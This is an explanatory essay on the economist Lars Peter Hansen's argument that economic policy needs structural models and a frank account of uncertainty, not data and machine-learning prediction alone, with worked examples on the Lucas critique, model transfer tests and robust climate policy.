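# Lars Peter Hansen on the limits of machine learning and big data for economic policy

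## Who Hansen is and what he has said about data and machine learning

Lars Peter Hansen is an economist and statistician at the University of Chicago who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics. He holds that people cannot settle questions of economic policy with data alone. They also need a model of how the economy works, and should say openly how uncertain that model is. Hansen traces this view back to the 1880s, but it is relevant to AI because governments, central banks and companies now have enormous data sets and software that finds patterns in them with little or no help from economic theory.

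Hansen took his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 1978, taught at Carnegie Mellon University until 1981 and has worked in Chicago ever since, according to *Uncertainty in Our Scientific Inputs Into Policy* (2024), Purdue University's announcement of a public conversation with him. He is best known for the generalized method of moments (GMM), a statistical technique he published in 1982 that lets economists test one part of an economic model without specifying the rest. His later work, much of it with fellow Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent, deals with investors, central bankers, governments setting climate policy and others who must make decisions without knowing the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

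### Testing one part of a model

Hansen wanted to study the link between share prices and the wider economy without having to build a full model of it. Such a model would need equations for households, firms, banks and the government, plus an account of what every investor knows, and an error in any of these can spoil the answer. When an interviewer asked him to explain his work to young students, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (2013), he described it as developing methods "to do something without having to do everything".

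The "something" is usually a single equation. Hansen (2013), in *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, his Nobel lecture, starts from this one:

$$E\left[\left(\frac{S_{t+\ell}}{S_t}\right)Y_{t+\ell}\;\Big|\;\mathcal{F}_t\right]=Q_t$$

Here $Q_t$ is the price of an asset today, $Y_{t+\ell}$ is what the asset pays $\ell$ periods later, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is what investors know today. The fraction with the two $S$ terms is the stochastic discount factor, which converts a future payment into its value today. It differs across possible futures because people value the same sum more in a slump, when they are short of money, than in a boom. The symbol $E$ means an average over those futures, weighted by their probabilities. The price of an asset is therefore the average of its discounted payoffs.

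To use the equation, the economist writes the discount factor as a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as how impatient investors are and how much they dislike risk. If the theory is right, the gap between price and discounted payoff should average out to zero over a long stretch of data, even after the economist multiplies it by anything investors knew at the time, such as the previous quarter's growth. Each of these averages is a "moment", and each gives one condition. The method picks the values that bring all the averages as close to zero as possible. When there are more conditions than unknowns, usually no choice of values makes every average exactly zero, and the size of the remainder is a test of the theory. The economist does not need to know everything investors knew, because the conditions also hold for any part of their information.

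Hansen sent the paper to *Econometrica* in March 1979, and the journal rejected the first draft. The applications won people over, though they did not turn out as he had planned. Hansen told the Minneapolis Fed's magazine (Clement 2015, *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen*) that he and his co-author Kenneth Singleton had expected to measure quantities such as investors' aversion to risk and use the numbers in bigger models. Instead they found that the standard models of the day did not fit the data. Investors seemed to demand more compensation for risk than those models could explain, and the amount varied over time. "Empirical puzzles only have meaning relative to a class of models," he said of the episode.

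That remark is a fair guide to how Hansen thinks about data in general. In his Nobel lecture he wrote that a researcher using his method "lets the data speak" (the quotation marks are his), because the researcher takes the probabilities of future events from the historical record instead of specifying them in advance. But the discount factor comes from economics, and without it the researcher would have no gap to average and nothing to test against the data.

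### Prediction, counterfactuals and structure

A predictive model captures patterns in data and uses them to forecast new cases like the old ones, without describing why the patterns hold. For example, a model fitted to ten years of a city's bus ticket records might forecast next Tuesday's passenger numbers very well from the weekday, the weather and the school calendar. Machine learning is the name for methods that let a computer fit flexible predictive models to data. They range from random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, to neural networks, which pass data through layers of adjustable numbers. With enough records, these methods might find that drizzle increases bus ridership on school days and reduces it on Sundays, even if nobody at the bus company had thought to look for that pattern.

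Now the council asks how many people would ride the bus if it abolished fares, which the city has never done. The answer is a counterfactual, meaning what would happen, or would have happened, under conditions other than those observed. One way to estimate it is with a structural model, which describes how people and firms make decisions so that an analyst can work out what they would do under a different policy. For the buses, the model would describe how a commuter weighs money against time and comfort when choosing between the bus, the car and a bicycle. The analyst sets the fare to zero and works out who switches.

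The ticket records still matter here because past fare changes help show how much commuters care about money. But someone first had to propose that commuters weigh money against time, and that assumption may be wrong. A structural model lets economists draw conclusions beyond the data, but those conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. Hansen has spent much of his career studying both what such models can add to the data and how they depend on their assumptions.

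### What he has said, from 2013 to 2026

Only one sentence in the statements below mentions machine learning, and Hansen wrote it in 2018. The rest are about evidence, models and experts in general, so applying them to machine learning is an inference.

The Nobel lecture, which he gave at Stockholm University on 8 December 2013, is mostly about financial markets, but it includes a definition on which his later remarks rely. Structural econometrics, he said, aims to provide a framework for analysing policy and studying counterfactuals. He also explained that, by the law of large numbers, averages approach their true values as a sample grows, so a long enough history reveals the features of the economy that stay the same over time. Many economists build on this by assuming "rational expectations", which means that the people in a model hold the beliefs about the future that the model implies.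 Hansen had used this assumption for decades. In the lecture he pointed out how much it requires of those people, and added that model builders often cannot tell what information to assume they have or how much confidence they place in it.

*Meet Lars*, a profile on his website, illustrates the difficulty more simply. Drawing balls from an urn will eventually tell you what is in it, unless the number of balls changes while you are drawing. The profile likens financial systems to the changing urn. The problem applies to data of every kind, and a faster computer does not remove it, although a method that detects change quickly might reduce it.

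Hansen still thought models should be questioned. He said in the lecture that all models simplify, so it is "specious" to criticize one merely for being wrong. A useful criticism shows that the model has missed something essential to the question. Two years later, in the conversation with Clement, he criticized the people who use models, particularly economists who give policymakers more certainty than the evidence supports.

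Hansen's remark on machine learning comes from *Purely Evidence-Based Policy Doesn't Exist*, a short essay for general readers that Chicago Booth, the university's business school, published in its *Review* in February 2018. He considers the slogan "evidence-based policy" a misnomer because evidence usually needs interpretation. Late in the essay, he writes that we can collect a great deal of data, that we have powerful hardware to store and process it, and that "we have machine-learning techniques to find patterns in them". He cautions, however, that a lot of important questions concern "fundamentally dynamic problems" in areas where, along some dimensions, "our knowledge is sparse". A dynamic problem is one in which today's decision changes the situation people will face later. He gives two examples: how to oversee financial markets so as to limit the chance of a big crisis, and which economic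 policies to adopt against climate change.

The passage is brief, and it is easy to read too much into it. Hansen implies that a tool for finding patterns will not by itself supply the missing knowledge about crises or climate policy. This rests on his general argument that data record what happened, while models let us compare it with what would have happened. He does not discuss any particular algorithm, compare a machine-learning forecast with an economist's, or claim that pattern-finding is useless, and in the same essay he welcomes new data, which he thinks add much richness to economic analysis. He was writing almost five years before the release of ChatGPT, when "find patterns" was a reasonable description of what most economists took machine learning to be for. The essay does not address whether that description also fits systems that write code, prove theorems or propose models of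 their own.

His next comment on rich data was more constructive. Luohan Academy's *Academy Dialogues* (2019) reports a conversation with Hansen on 24 December 2019. He sat on the academic committee of the academy, a research institute at Alibaba's innovation park in Hangzhou, China. "Evidence is critical, but we need a more comprehensive lens" to turn it into good policies, he said. According to the academy's summary, he saw the challenge ahead as building models that suit the new data sets, and then using the data sensibly. This view gives no support to an economist who keeps the models of the 1980s and ignores what a payments company can now observe.

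From then on, Hansen's public remarks are nearly all about uncertainty. On 17 October 2024, Purdue University held a public conversation with him, subtitled with a question about whether to "disguise" or "embrace" the uncertainty in the science behind policy. That December he was the guest on *Choosing with Uncertainty* (2024), a 48-minute episode of the podcast The Pie. The host was Ben Krause, executive director of the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago. Their topics included what happens when the public loses confidence in scientific authority and whether scientists, including economists, are overconfident. Neither Purdue's announcement nor the episode description mentions machine learning.

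Hansen's recent statement closest to the 2018 passage comes from *Lars Peter Hansen on Uncertainties in the Age of Climate Change* (2025), an episode of Carry the Two, a podcast by a Chicago mathematics institute. He discusses the limits of data in it, but not machine learning. When the host asked which uncertainties had mattered most in his analysis of climate policy, Hansen brought up the economic damage from a warmer climate. He said we are pushing economies into places they have not been before, so "we can't just look at historical evidence" to predict what will happen. Part of any damage estimate has to be what he called subjective, meaning that it depends on the modeller's judgement. This fills in something the essay had left vague. Knowledge of climate damages is sparse because the relevant events have not happened yet, and more data about the past would help only to the extent that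 the past resembles the future.

Hansen uses computing in his own research. In the same Carry the Two interview, he said that he and his colleagues build numerical techniques to find out which of a model's many uncertainties would change a decision, and that they have begun to work with applied mathematicians who know more about computation than they do. A model with several uncertain parts, each with its own range of possibilities, soon becomes too large to examine by hand. Hansen therefore uses the computer to search for the places where an error in the model would matter most, so that scientists know where better information is worth having. This means analyzing a model that economists have already written down, which is different from finding patterns in raw data.

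In 2026 Hansen lectured in Rio de Janeiro and Hanoi, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond interviewed him in November. He also gave the Bradley Lecture at the University of Georgia on 3 April. His abstract for it, in the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *2026 Bradley Lecture* (2026), does not mention machine learning. In it he promises a way to join two traditions: decision theory, which now has formal tools for ambiguity (uncertainty about which of several models or probabilities to trust), and control engineering, whose practitioners design rules that still work acceptably when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. His example is again climate change. He titled his after-dinner talk *Why Uncertainty Can be a Call to Action*, an idea he had already expressed in the 2018 essay, where he warned that anyone in economics who waits for complete certainty "will be waiting a long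 time".

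## Can prediction from data guide policy without an economic model?

Sometimes it can. A good forecast is enough when the decision has no effect on the outcome in the forecast. Hansen's argument concerns decisions that do have such an effect. He never set it out as a list, but the 2018 essay he wrote for Chicago Booth rests on four premises:

1. Policymakers ask what would happen under conditions that nobody has yet observed.
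2. Patterns in old data can change when policy changes.
3. Comparing one policy with another therefore takes a model.
4. On large dynamic questions, such as how to prevent financial crises, the relevant data are few.

Hansen states most of this outright, but for the claim that patterns change with policy, he only cites a 1976 paper by his Chicago colleague Robert Lucas.

Hansen traces the argument to earlier economists. He quotes Alfred Marshall, who in 1885 warned against the theorist who "professes to let facts and figures speak for themselves" while hiding his own part in selecting them. In 1947 Tjalling Koopmans published "Measurement without Theory", an essay on the limits of some well-known evidence about business cycles, an economy's swings between boom and slump. Koopmans was a leading member of the Cowles Commission, an economic research organisation then in Chicago and now at Yale.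 Jacob Marschak and Leo Hurwicz, who also had ties to the commission, returned to the theme before Lucas did.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that economists have concentrated on policy decisions that depend on cause and effect, and have neglected a large number that require only prediction. They compare a policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The rain dance is worth the money only if it causes rain. The umbrella decision requires just the chance of rain, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. The paper appeared three years before Hansen's essay and is not about him, but its argument directly challenges his first premise.

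They put the difference in one equation. A policymaker chooses $X_0$ to get the highest payoff $\pi$, which also depends on an outcome $Y$, such as rain:

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The left side is how much the payoff changes when the decision changes. The prediction term is the decision's direct effect on the payoff, which for an umbrella depends on how much it rains. The causation term is the effect the decision has on the payoff by changing the outcome. The causation term is zero for an umbrella, and the prediction term is zero for a rain dance.

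Their real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. An operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010. They fitted a predictive model to two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, more than 40% did. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, which would have made the question partly causal. By their estimate, giving the riskiest tenth of the operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158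 million a year.

The calculation contains no structural model and does not seem to need one. But Athey (2019) points out in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* that the people at highest risk are not always those whom a decision helps or harms most. Who benefits is a causal question, and answering it takes different data. For the joint operations, the team checked signs of need such as visits for joint pain, and these did not vary significantly with predicted risk. Athey also warns that people may react to the forecast. Borrowers can change their habits to look creditworthy if lenders score them by their mobile phone records, and villagers can make their houses look poorer if aid goes to houses that look poor in satellite images.

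Hansen could accept the Medicare result and keep most of his argument. His examples are financial regulation and climate policy, where policymakers act to change the outcome, so the causation term cannot be zero. The first premise is true of those decisions, though not of policy in general.

### When people adjust to the policy

Lucas argued that a change of policy alters what people expect, and so what they choose to do. An equation that fitted their behaviour under the old policy may then fail under the new one. According to the short history in *Economic World Model* (2026), this argument, known as the Lucas critique, strengthened the case for structural models that derive people's decisions from their preferences, expectations and constraints.

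An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that in some country, with all figures in per cent,

$$\text{unemployment}=5-0.5\times(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation}).$$

When prices rise faster than workers expected at the time they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more. For years inflation has stayed near 2%, and people expect 2%. Putting that number into the equation gives

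$$\text{unemployment}=6-0.5\times\text{inflation}.$$

An analyst who has never thought about expectations can find this second line in the data, and it will fit well. It predicts that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. If the government raises inflation to 6%, the forecast is right at first, because people still expect 2%. Once they come to expect 6%, the bracketed term in the true equation falls to zero and unemployment returns to its original 5%, but inflation is now three times as high.

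With ten times as many observations from the old regime, the analyst would estimate the 6 and the 0.5 more precisely and be more confident in the wrong forecast. A more flexible algorithm would not help either, because expected inflation hardly moved in those years and left no pattern to find. Records from countries where expectations did move might help, but someone would first have to realise that expectations were worth measuring.

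The Chicago economist Kevin Murphy applied the same reasoning to machine learning when he discussed the essay with Hansen on a panel for Chicago Booth Review. He said people who use these methods for prediction often do not care why they work, but "the why it works is probably gonna change when you change policy." Hansen was more specific than in the essay. He said that to the extent machine learning had succeeded in the private sector, it was at "very, very short-term forecasting", which the old line in the invented country also does well for a while. Without economic structure, he said, machine learning would be stuck with questions of that kind "at best".

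It is less clear how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) collects conflicting findings. Rudebusch (2005) found that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. Lindé (2001) had argued that a standard test cannot detect the problem in samples as small as those macroeconomists have. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020) argued that the estimated slope of the relationship between inflation and unemployment changed because central banks had changed how they set policy, much as Lucas would have expected. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) reported the finding most awkward for Hansen. They compared models in which people look ahead, the kind that Lucas's argument favours, with simpler models that rely on past patterns. Some of the forward-looking models appeared less stable when policy changed,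 which can happen if a model misrepresents how people form expectations.

The size of the change also matters, and the critique has most force against large and lasting changes. Economists can estimate how the economy reacted to past surprises in interest rates and use the estimates to forecast what a different path of rates would do. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on such estimates and concedes that they would fail if people noticed a systematic change and adjusted. The defence, which goes back to Leeper and Zha (2003), is that people would take a long time to notice a modest change. If the invented government let inflation drift up to 2.5% for a few months, expectations would probably stay near 2% and the old line would still be a good guide. Even *Predictive economics* (2025), which defends the use of machine-learning forecasts in economics, accepts the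 critique for changes of regime to which people adapt strategically.

### Estimating effects without a full model

Hotel prices and occupancy rise together, because hotels charge more as they fill up. A hotel chain can therefore use a predictive model to infer, correctly, from a rival's high prices that the rival is nearly full. But if the chain mistook this pattern for cause and effect, it would raise its own prices to attract guests. Athey uses this example to separate prediction from causal inference, which estimates what happens when someone changes the price. To estimate that effect, the chain needs price changes unrelated to demand, so it could vary prices at random or use changes in its costs. Neither method requires it to model how travellers decide where to stay, and this is the main objection to Hansen's third premise.

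Some researchers have adapted machine learning to such questions. Ordinary methods choose the model that best predicts data held back from the fitting. Causal methods need a different target because held-back data do not contain the true effect of a price rise, since nobody observes the same guest facing both prices on the same night. The causal forest, a causal method Athey developed with Stefan Wager, uses many decision trees to find groups for whom a treatment has a larger or smaller effect.

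Athey is enthusiastic about this work, but she thinks machine learning adds little to the question of whether economists could learn an effect even from infinite data. The answer depends on assumptions, such as random assignment, that economists often cannot test with the data. For policies nobody has tried, economists use structural models like the one for the bus fares. Her example is Daniel McFadden's work in the early 1970s on transport choices, which let economists estimate the effect of extending a city's rail system.

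Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize for work on causal effects, disagree about how useful machine learning is. In a discussion filmed for Nobel Conversations, Imbens described an experiment that changed the order of search results. Someone looking for a picture of Britney Spears will find it whether it comes first or third, he said, but the order matters a lot to someone looking for the best econometrics book. Machine learning can search through many such differences. Angrist called this a marketing problem. In his own research on charter schools, which are publicly funded but free to set their own curriculum, he wants to know whether poorer children gain more. He could not imagine acting on an estimate for children with one complicated combination of family income, test scores and school history. He also suspected that another model would fit almost as well and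 reverse the result. He had seen a random forest produce very precise but nonsensical results when it replaced a standard method in a study he trusted.

Imbens granted that the effects of schooling vary too little between children for such detail to be very useful, but he thought many other settings were different. The host, Isaiah Andrews, suggested that researchers first decide what quantity they want, then work out how they would recover it with unlimited data, and only then use machine learning to estimate the parts. Hansen would have little reason to object to this approach.

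Whether the third premise holds depends largely on what counts as a model. Hansen asks in his essay for "a modeling or conceptual framework", and an experimenter's assumption that chance alone decided who got the treatment is arguably a framework. If that assumption is enough, experiments don't refute the premise, but it requires very little. If the premise requires a structural model, experiments refute it for any policy that a government can try on a small scale. Hansen has a good reply for the policies that interest him most. Macroeconomists can run few experiments, and he said on the panel that laboratory experiments capture very short-term responses at best, while many policy questions depend on long-term ones.

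### Few crises, and what counts as evidence

Hansen's essay describes two economic historians at Northwestern University, Robert Gordon and Joel Mokyr, who disagree about the future despite knowing the same history. Gordon regards the century from 1870 to 1970 as unique, because many of its inventions could happen only once. Mokyr expects faster progress than ever, partly because new technology creates problems that require more technology to solve. Hansen thinks they disagree because the evidence is inconclusive and each adds his own judgement. More historical data would probably not settle the matter, because there has been only one industrial revolution and the question is whether anything like it will happen again.

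Latin America looks more promising. Hansen helped oversee a project on the fiscal and monetary histories of its countries, which he describes as accidental and sometimes costly experiments. Neighbours with similar cultures followed different policies and got very different results. But without a framework, he writes, we are left with one story for Colombia, another for Brazil and another for Argentina. Several countries make a bigger sample than one, which weakens the fourth premise a little. To pool them, though, a researcher has to decide in which respects a budget crisis in Brazil resembles one in Argentina, and can't settle that from the records alone.

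Murphy went further on the Chicago Booth Review panel, saying that we need theory to recognize evidence as well as to interpret it. Suppose a government that has never taxed oil wants to know what a tax would do. An analyst who looks only for past oil taxes might find one in a single state, which is a poor guide to a national tax, and the state will have had its own reasons for adopting it. But oil prices have jumped many times for other reasons, and buyers and sellers responded each time. If drivers care what they pay and not why the price went up, each of those increases is evidence about the tax. Murphy did not expect great precision, but said that an estimate right to within 50% is "not a terrible number".

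Hansen called this "a really fundamental point" and added that econometric models are meant to carry knowledge from places with rich data to places without. The point also changes the fourth premise. Data on a question may be scarce only because nobody has yet seen what other data bear on it, and a theory can identify more. But the theory has to be right about which situations are alike. Drivers may put up with a price spike they expect to pass, but buy a smaller car in response to a tax they think is permanent.

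### Testing models on unfamiliar cases

Hansen and Murphy both assume that economic structure helps a model predict cases it has not seen. The most direct test of this assumption is *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022). It uses data from experiments in which people put a value on simple lotteries. A person might say, for example, that an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth the same as $3 for sure. The data came from 44 groups of subjects in 14 published papers, with between 72 and 8,906 observations per group.

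The team compared two economic models with two machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory describes people who weigh each prize by its probability and may dislike risk. Prospect theory adds that they may misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods, a random forest and a kernel regression, used no theory of how people value lotteries.

When the researchers fitted and tested the methods on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's average error 1.06 times that of the random forest. The researchers then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. Across all the pairs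 of groups, the 5th percentile was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but the 95th percentile was much higher for the random forest, at 6.42 compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

The forest appears to have done badly because it had to value lotteries unlike those in its training data, more than because the people differed. Thirty of the groups, each from a different country, had valued nearly identical sets of lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on those groups alone, they could not tell the methods apart by their transfer errors. In the team's example, a method is trained only on an even chance of $10 or nothing, valued at $3, and must then value a lottery that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise. A decision tree predicts $3 again, because its training data contained no other value. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, which is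 sensible for a lottery that never pays less than $10. Fitting the methods to three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, so broader data can replace some of the theory.

This is good evidence that economic structure helps with extrapolation, but weaker evidence about policy, because nobody in these experiments was reacting to a new rule. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites a study closer to policy, by Gechter and colleagues (2019), in which structural models produced better recommendations than black-box methods for cash payments to families in new places. Liang, who also worked on the lottery study, thinks more evidence is needed to judge how broadly the result applies.

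Newer machine-learning models may carry over better than a random forest. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tested a Google model trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. The test used the choices of a thousand American adults in eight areas, including risk, waiting for money and sharing it with others. Aguiar hid one person's choices in one area and had the model predict them from that person's other choices. Its error was 17% lower than that of a forecast based on the typical answer. The advantage vanished when he shuffled the visible choices between people, so the model was using information about the individual. The model was also given 100 other people's answers to the hidden questions, which makes the task easier than predicting behaviour in a setting with no data. Aguiar cautions that a model can carry over between areas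 and still fail when policy changes.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tests policy changes in simulated economies. Xu generated data from dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are structural models of a whole economy, and trained neural networks on it to predict what would happen next. The networks did well under familiar conditions, but their errors were up to about 40 times larger after extreme shocks. Some new policy rules pushed the economy into conditions that the training data had not covered. In those cases, training the same networks on simulated data from rare conditions and alternative rules cut the error by a factor of between 10 and 280. The errors were already small where a new rule kept the economy within a narrower range than before. These results fit Hansen's argument, but they come from a setting where the structural model is true by construction,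 which is never the case in a real economy.

To test the methods on real economies, researchers would need data from before and after many policy changes. They could then fit each method to the earlier period and score it on the later one. Andrews and colleagues note that their method would work on such pairs if the pairs were comparable with one another. There may never be enough such pairs for financial crises.

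## How Hansen measures uncertainty, and his warning against overconfidence

Economic structure helps a model predict unfamiliar cases only if the structure is roughly right, and Hansen does not take that for granted. Hansen and Sargent's online chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Under ambiguity, there are several models and no agreed way to weight them. Misspecification means a model's probabilities are wrong in ways nobody has identified.

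Suppose the council that wants to abolish bus fares hires an analyst, whose structural model predicts 20% more passengers, with an error band from 17% to 23%. The analyst got the band by running the model many times with different weather, fuel prices and school holidays, each as likely as in the past, so the band covers risk. A second analyst's model, in which free buses attract people who used to walk as well as people who used to drive, fits the old ticket records equally well but predicts 35%. The council now faces ambiguity, because it can't tell from the records which model to trust. Both models may also be misspecified. For example, the extra passengers may slow the buses so much that regular commuters go back to their cars, which neither analyst considered. Even a band wide enough to include both forecasts would not allow for that.

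### A rule for models that may be wrong

The usual theory of decisions assumes complete trust in the model. Hansen and Sargent (2007), in *Robustness*, asked what to do without that trust, and adapted an answer from control engineering. The decision-maker imagines an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to make a policy look as bad as possible, but who pays a penalty for every change. The value of the policy is

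$$\min_q\left\{E_q[u]+\theta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right\}=-\theta\log E_p\left[e^{-u/\theta}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the payoff from each outcome, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to outcome $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the opponent gives it. $E_q[u]$ is the average payoff under the opponent's probabilities, and $E_p$ is an average under the model's. The sum is the relative entropy of $q$ from $p$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. $\theta$ (theta) sets the size of the penalty. A high $\theta$ penalizes changes heavily, which suits a decision-maker who nearly trusts the model, and a low $\theta$ suits one who does not.

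The right-hand side gives the minimum directly. The opponent reaches it by multiplying each of the model's probabilities by $e^{-u/\theta}$, which is larger for worse outcomes, and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

In an invented example, policy A yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, an average of 7, while policy B yields 5 for certain. Someone who trusts the model chooses A. At $\theta=100$, A is worth about 6.6 under the formula, so the decision-maker still chooses it. At $\theta=10$, the opponent raises the probability of the bad outcome from 10% to 69%. The average payoff under those probabilities is −10.7, and the penalty adds back 10.0. A is then worth about −0.7, so the decision-maker chooses B.

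The 69% is a worst-case probability, not a forecast. Hansen and Sargent use such probabilities to find policies that still work when the model is wrong, and they warn against reading them as anyone's confident beliefs. They use the same formula for ambiguity, but the opponent then shifts weight between models, such as the two bus models, instead of between outcomes. The penalties for ambiguity and misspecification can differ, because someone may doubt the weights on a set of models more than the models themselves.

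One objection is that whoever picks $\theta$ picks the policy. An official who prefers B needs only to set $\theta$ below about 27. Hansen and Sargent reply by looking at how hard it would be to tell the opponent's probabilities from the model's in actual data. Their early paper *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* describes decision rules that are robust to "allowable statistical discrepancies". There is little reason to guard against an alternative that past data would easily have exposed as false.

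Suppose governments have tried ten policies similar to policy A. A statistician sees how many failed and must say whether the true chance of failure is the model's 10% or the opponent's higher figure. The table shows how often the statistician would be wrong, averaged over the two possibilities. An error rate of 50% is no better than tossing a coin.

| $\theta$ | Value of A | Opponent's probability of the bad outcome | Error rate after ten trials |
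|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 13% | 44% |
| 27 | 5.0 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | −0.7 | 69% | 1% |

A failure rate of 69% would almost certainly have shown up in ten trials, so the caution at $\theta=10$ is excessive. The data cannot rule out a rate of 13%, and 25% is also hard to dismiss. After a hundred trials, however, the error rate for the 25% alternative would fall to about 2%, and the case for choosing B would be much weaker. With more data, a decision-maker can justify less caution. The method is therefore weakest on the questions that interest Hansen most, such as financial crises and severe warming, where the data exclude very few alternatives and people have to use their judgement.

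### Why uncertainty can call for action

Hansen's most recent application is to climate policy. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, a paper of which he is a co-author, imagine a single planner for the world economy. The planner decides how much to invest, how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research into a clean technology that would replace fossil fuels entirely. Four things are uncertain:

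- how productive ordinary investment will be;
- how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon, on which the team uses 144 climate models;
- how badly warming harms the economy, for which there are 20 possible damage curves, and the planner learns which is right at some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming;
- when the research will succeed.

A planner who trusts the model completely spends 0.63% of output on research at the start. This rises to 1.44% with some distrust and 3.34% with more. Emissions respond much less, falling from 9.32 billion tonnes of carbon to 9.01 and 8.48. The team also let the planner doubt one part of the model at a time. Doubt about the research alone raised spending to 1.23% or 2.23%, depending on the degree of distrust. Doubt about the climate models alone barely changed it. Doubt about damage from warming had the second-largest effect. Hansen told Carry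 the Two that the importance of research was "a little bit of a surprise", because many people had expected damage to matter most.

The direction of the result surprised him too. In a standard investment problem, people who become less sure of a project invest less in it, as the cautious decision-maker did with policy A. The climate planner also has that motive. In a simplified version of the model, where only the date of the discovery is uncertain, the median wait is 33 years under the model's own probabilities. Under the worst-case probabilities it is 43 years with some distrust and 66 with more, which makes research look like a poorer investment. But a discovery would also end emissions, and with them a large part of the uncertainty about the future. The more the planner dislikes uncertainty, the more valuable that reduction is, and over a wide range it outweighs the longer wait.

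Greater distrust doesn't always raise research spending. In the simplified model, spending rises from 0.75% of output to 2.88% as distrust grows, then drops to 1.55% when distrust becomes extreme. In earlier figures that Hansen (2025) showed in a talk also called *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, the planner at the most extreme setting spent 0.7%, slightly less than the 0.8% spent by a planner with no doubts. The result also depends on what the research is for. A technology that made fossil fuels only a little cleaner would remove less uncertainty, so the case for spending more on it would presumably be weaker.

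Hansen and Sargent criticise the "misplaced wisdom" that admitting uncertainty should make policymakers passive. Waiting brings better information, but the harm from delay can outweigh the value of that information. The climate planner acts before learning which damage curve is right, then adjusts. Just before finding out, a planner with some distrust typically spends 3.1% of output on research. Just afterwards, spending ranges from about 0.6% if the news is good to 6.6% if it is bad.

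Barnett and colleagues do not claim to know the right penalty, since they think researchers should not dictate how much society dislikes uncertainty. They report several values and let readers inspect the worst-case probabilities. For example, the chance that the clean technology arrives before the news about damage is 60% in the model, 47% with some distrust of the model and 22% with more. A reader who finds 22% far too pessimistic has a reason to reject the 3.34%.

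In some cases, the formula gives the same choices as complete trust in the model combined with a strong aversion to risk, so someone watching the planner choose between A and B could not tell whether the planner doubts the model or simply dislikes risk. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, Barnett and colleagues answer that this equivalence no longer holds once the planner doubts only one part of the model. The numbers are only illustrations either way. The team says a full calibration is not feasible for such a simplified model, and real climate policy involves many governments with different interests.

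### Experts who sound certain

Hansen wants policymakers to act without claiming to know more than they do, but he thinks the way they get advice makes this harder. On the Chicago Booth Review panel, he said that economists who want influence often make very confident statements that contradict one another. The public then wonders what economists know at all. Politicians feel obliged to tell voters that they are acting on full knowledge, so they are drawn to advisers who sound sure. Uncertain evidence also makes it easier for them to pick whatever supports the policy they already wanted.

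In his 2018 essay for Chicago Booth, Hansen quotes Friedrich Hayek, whose 1974 Nobel lecture was titled "The Pretence of Knowledge". Hayek warned that as long as the public expects more of science than it can deliver, some people will "pretend, and perhaps honestly believe" that they can meet the demand. Hansen adds that activist policies based on "a false pretense of knowledge" can do harm. He returned to the warning in the August 2025 talk, on a slide headed "Haunted by Hayek's forewarning".

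His main example is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. On the panel he called it naive to hand regulators a single figure when the published estimates were "all over the map". He is equally critical of people who want stronger climate policy but would rather not tell the public how much is unknown, because they fear the admission would lead to inaction. He finds that discussion "depressing", because a prudent decision does not require full knowledge. He made a similar argument about Covid-19 in an article titled, according to ProMarket's *Lars Peter Hansen* page, *During a Pandemic, Beware the Man of One Model*.

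As part of his remedy, Hansen wants economists to tell the public about accumulated findings that others have replicated, instead of the latest working papers. He compared the rush to publicity with cold fusion, a supposed breakthrough in physics that other scientists quickly discredited. He also thinks economists should separate their opinions from what the evidence supports, which he says newspaper opinion pieces rarely do.

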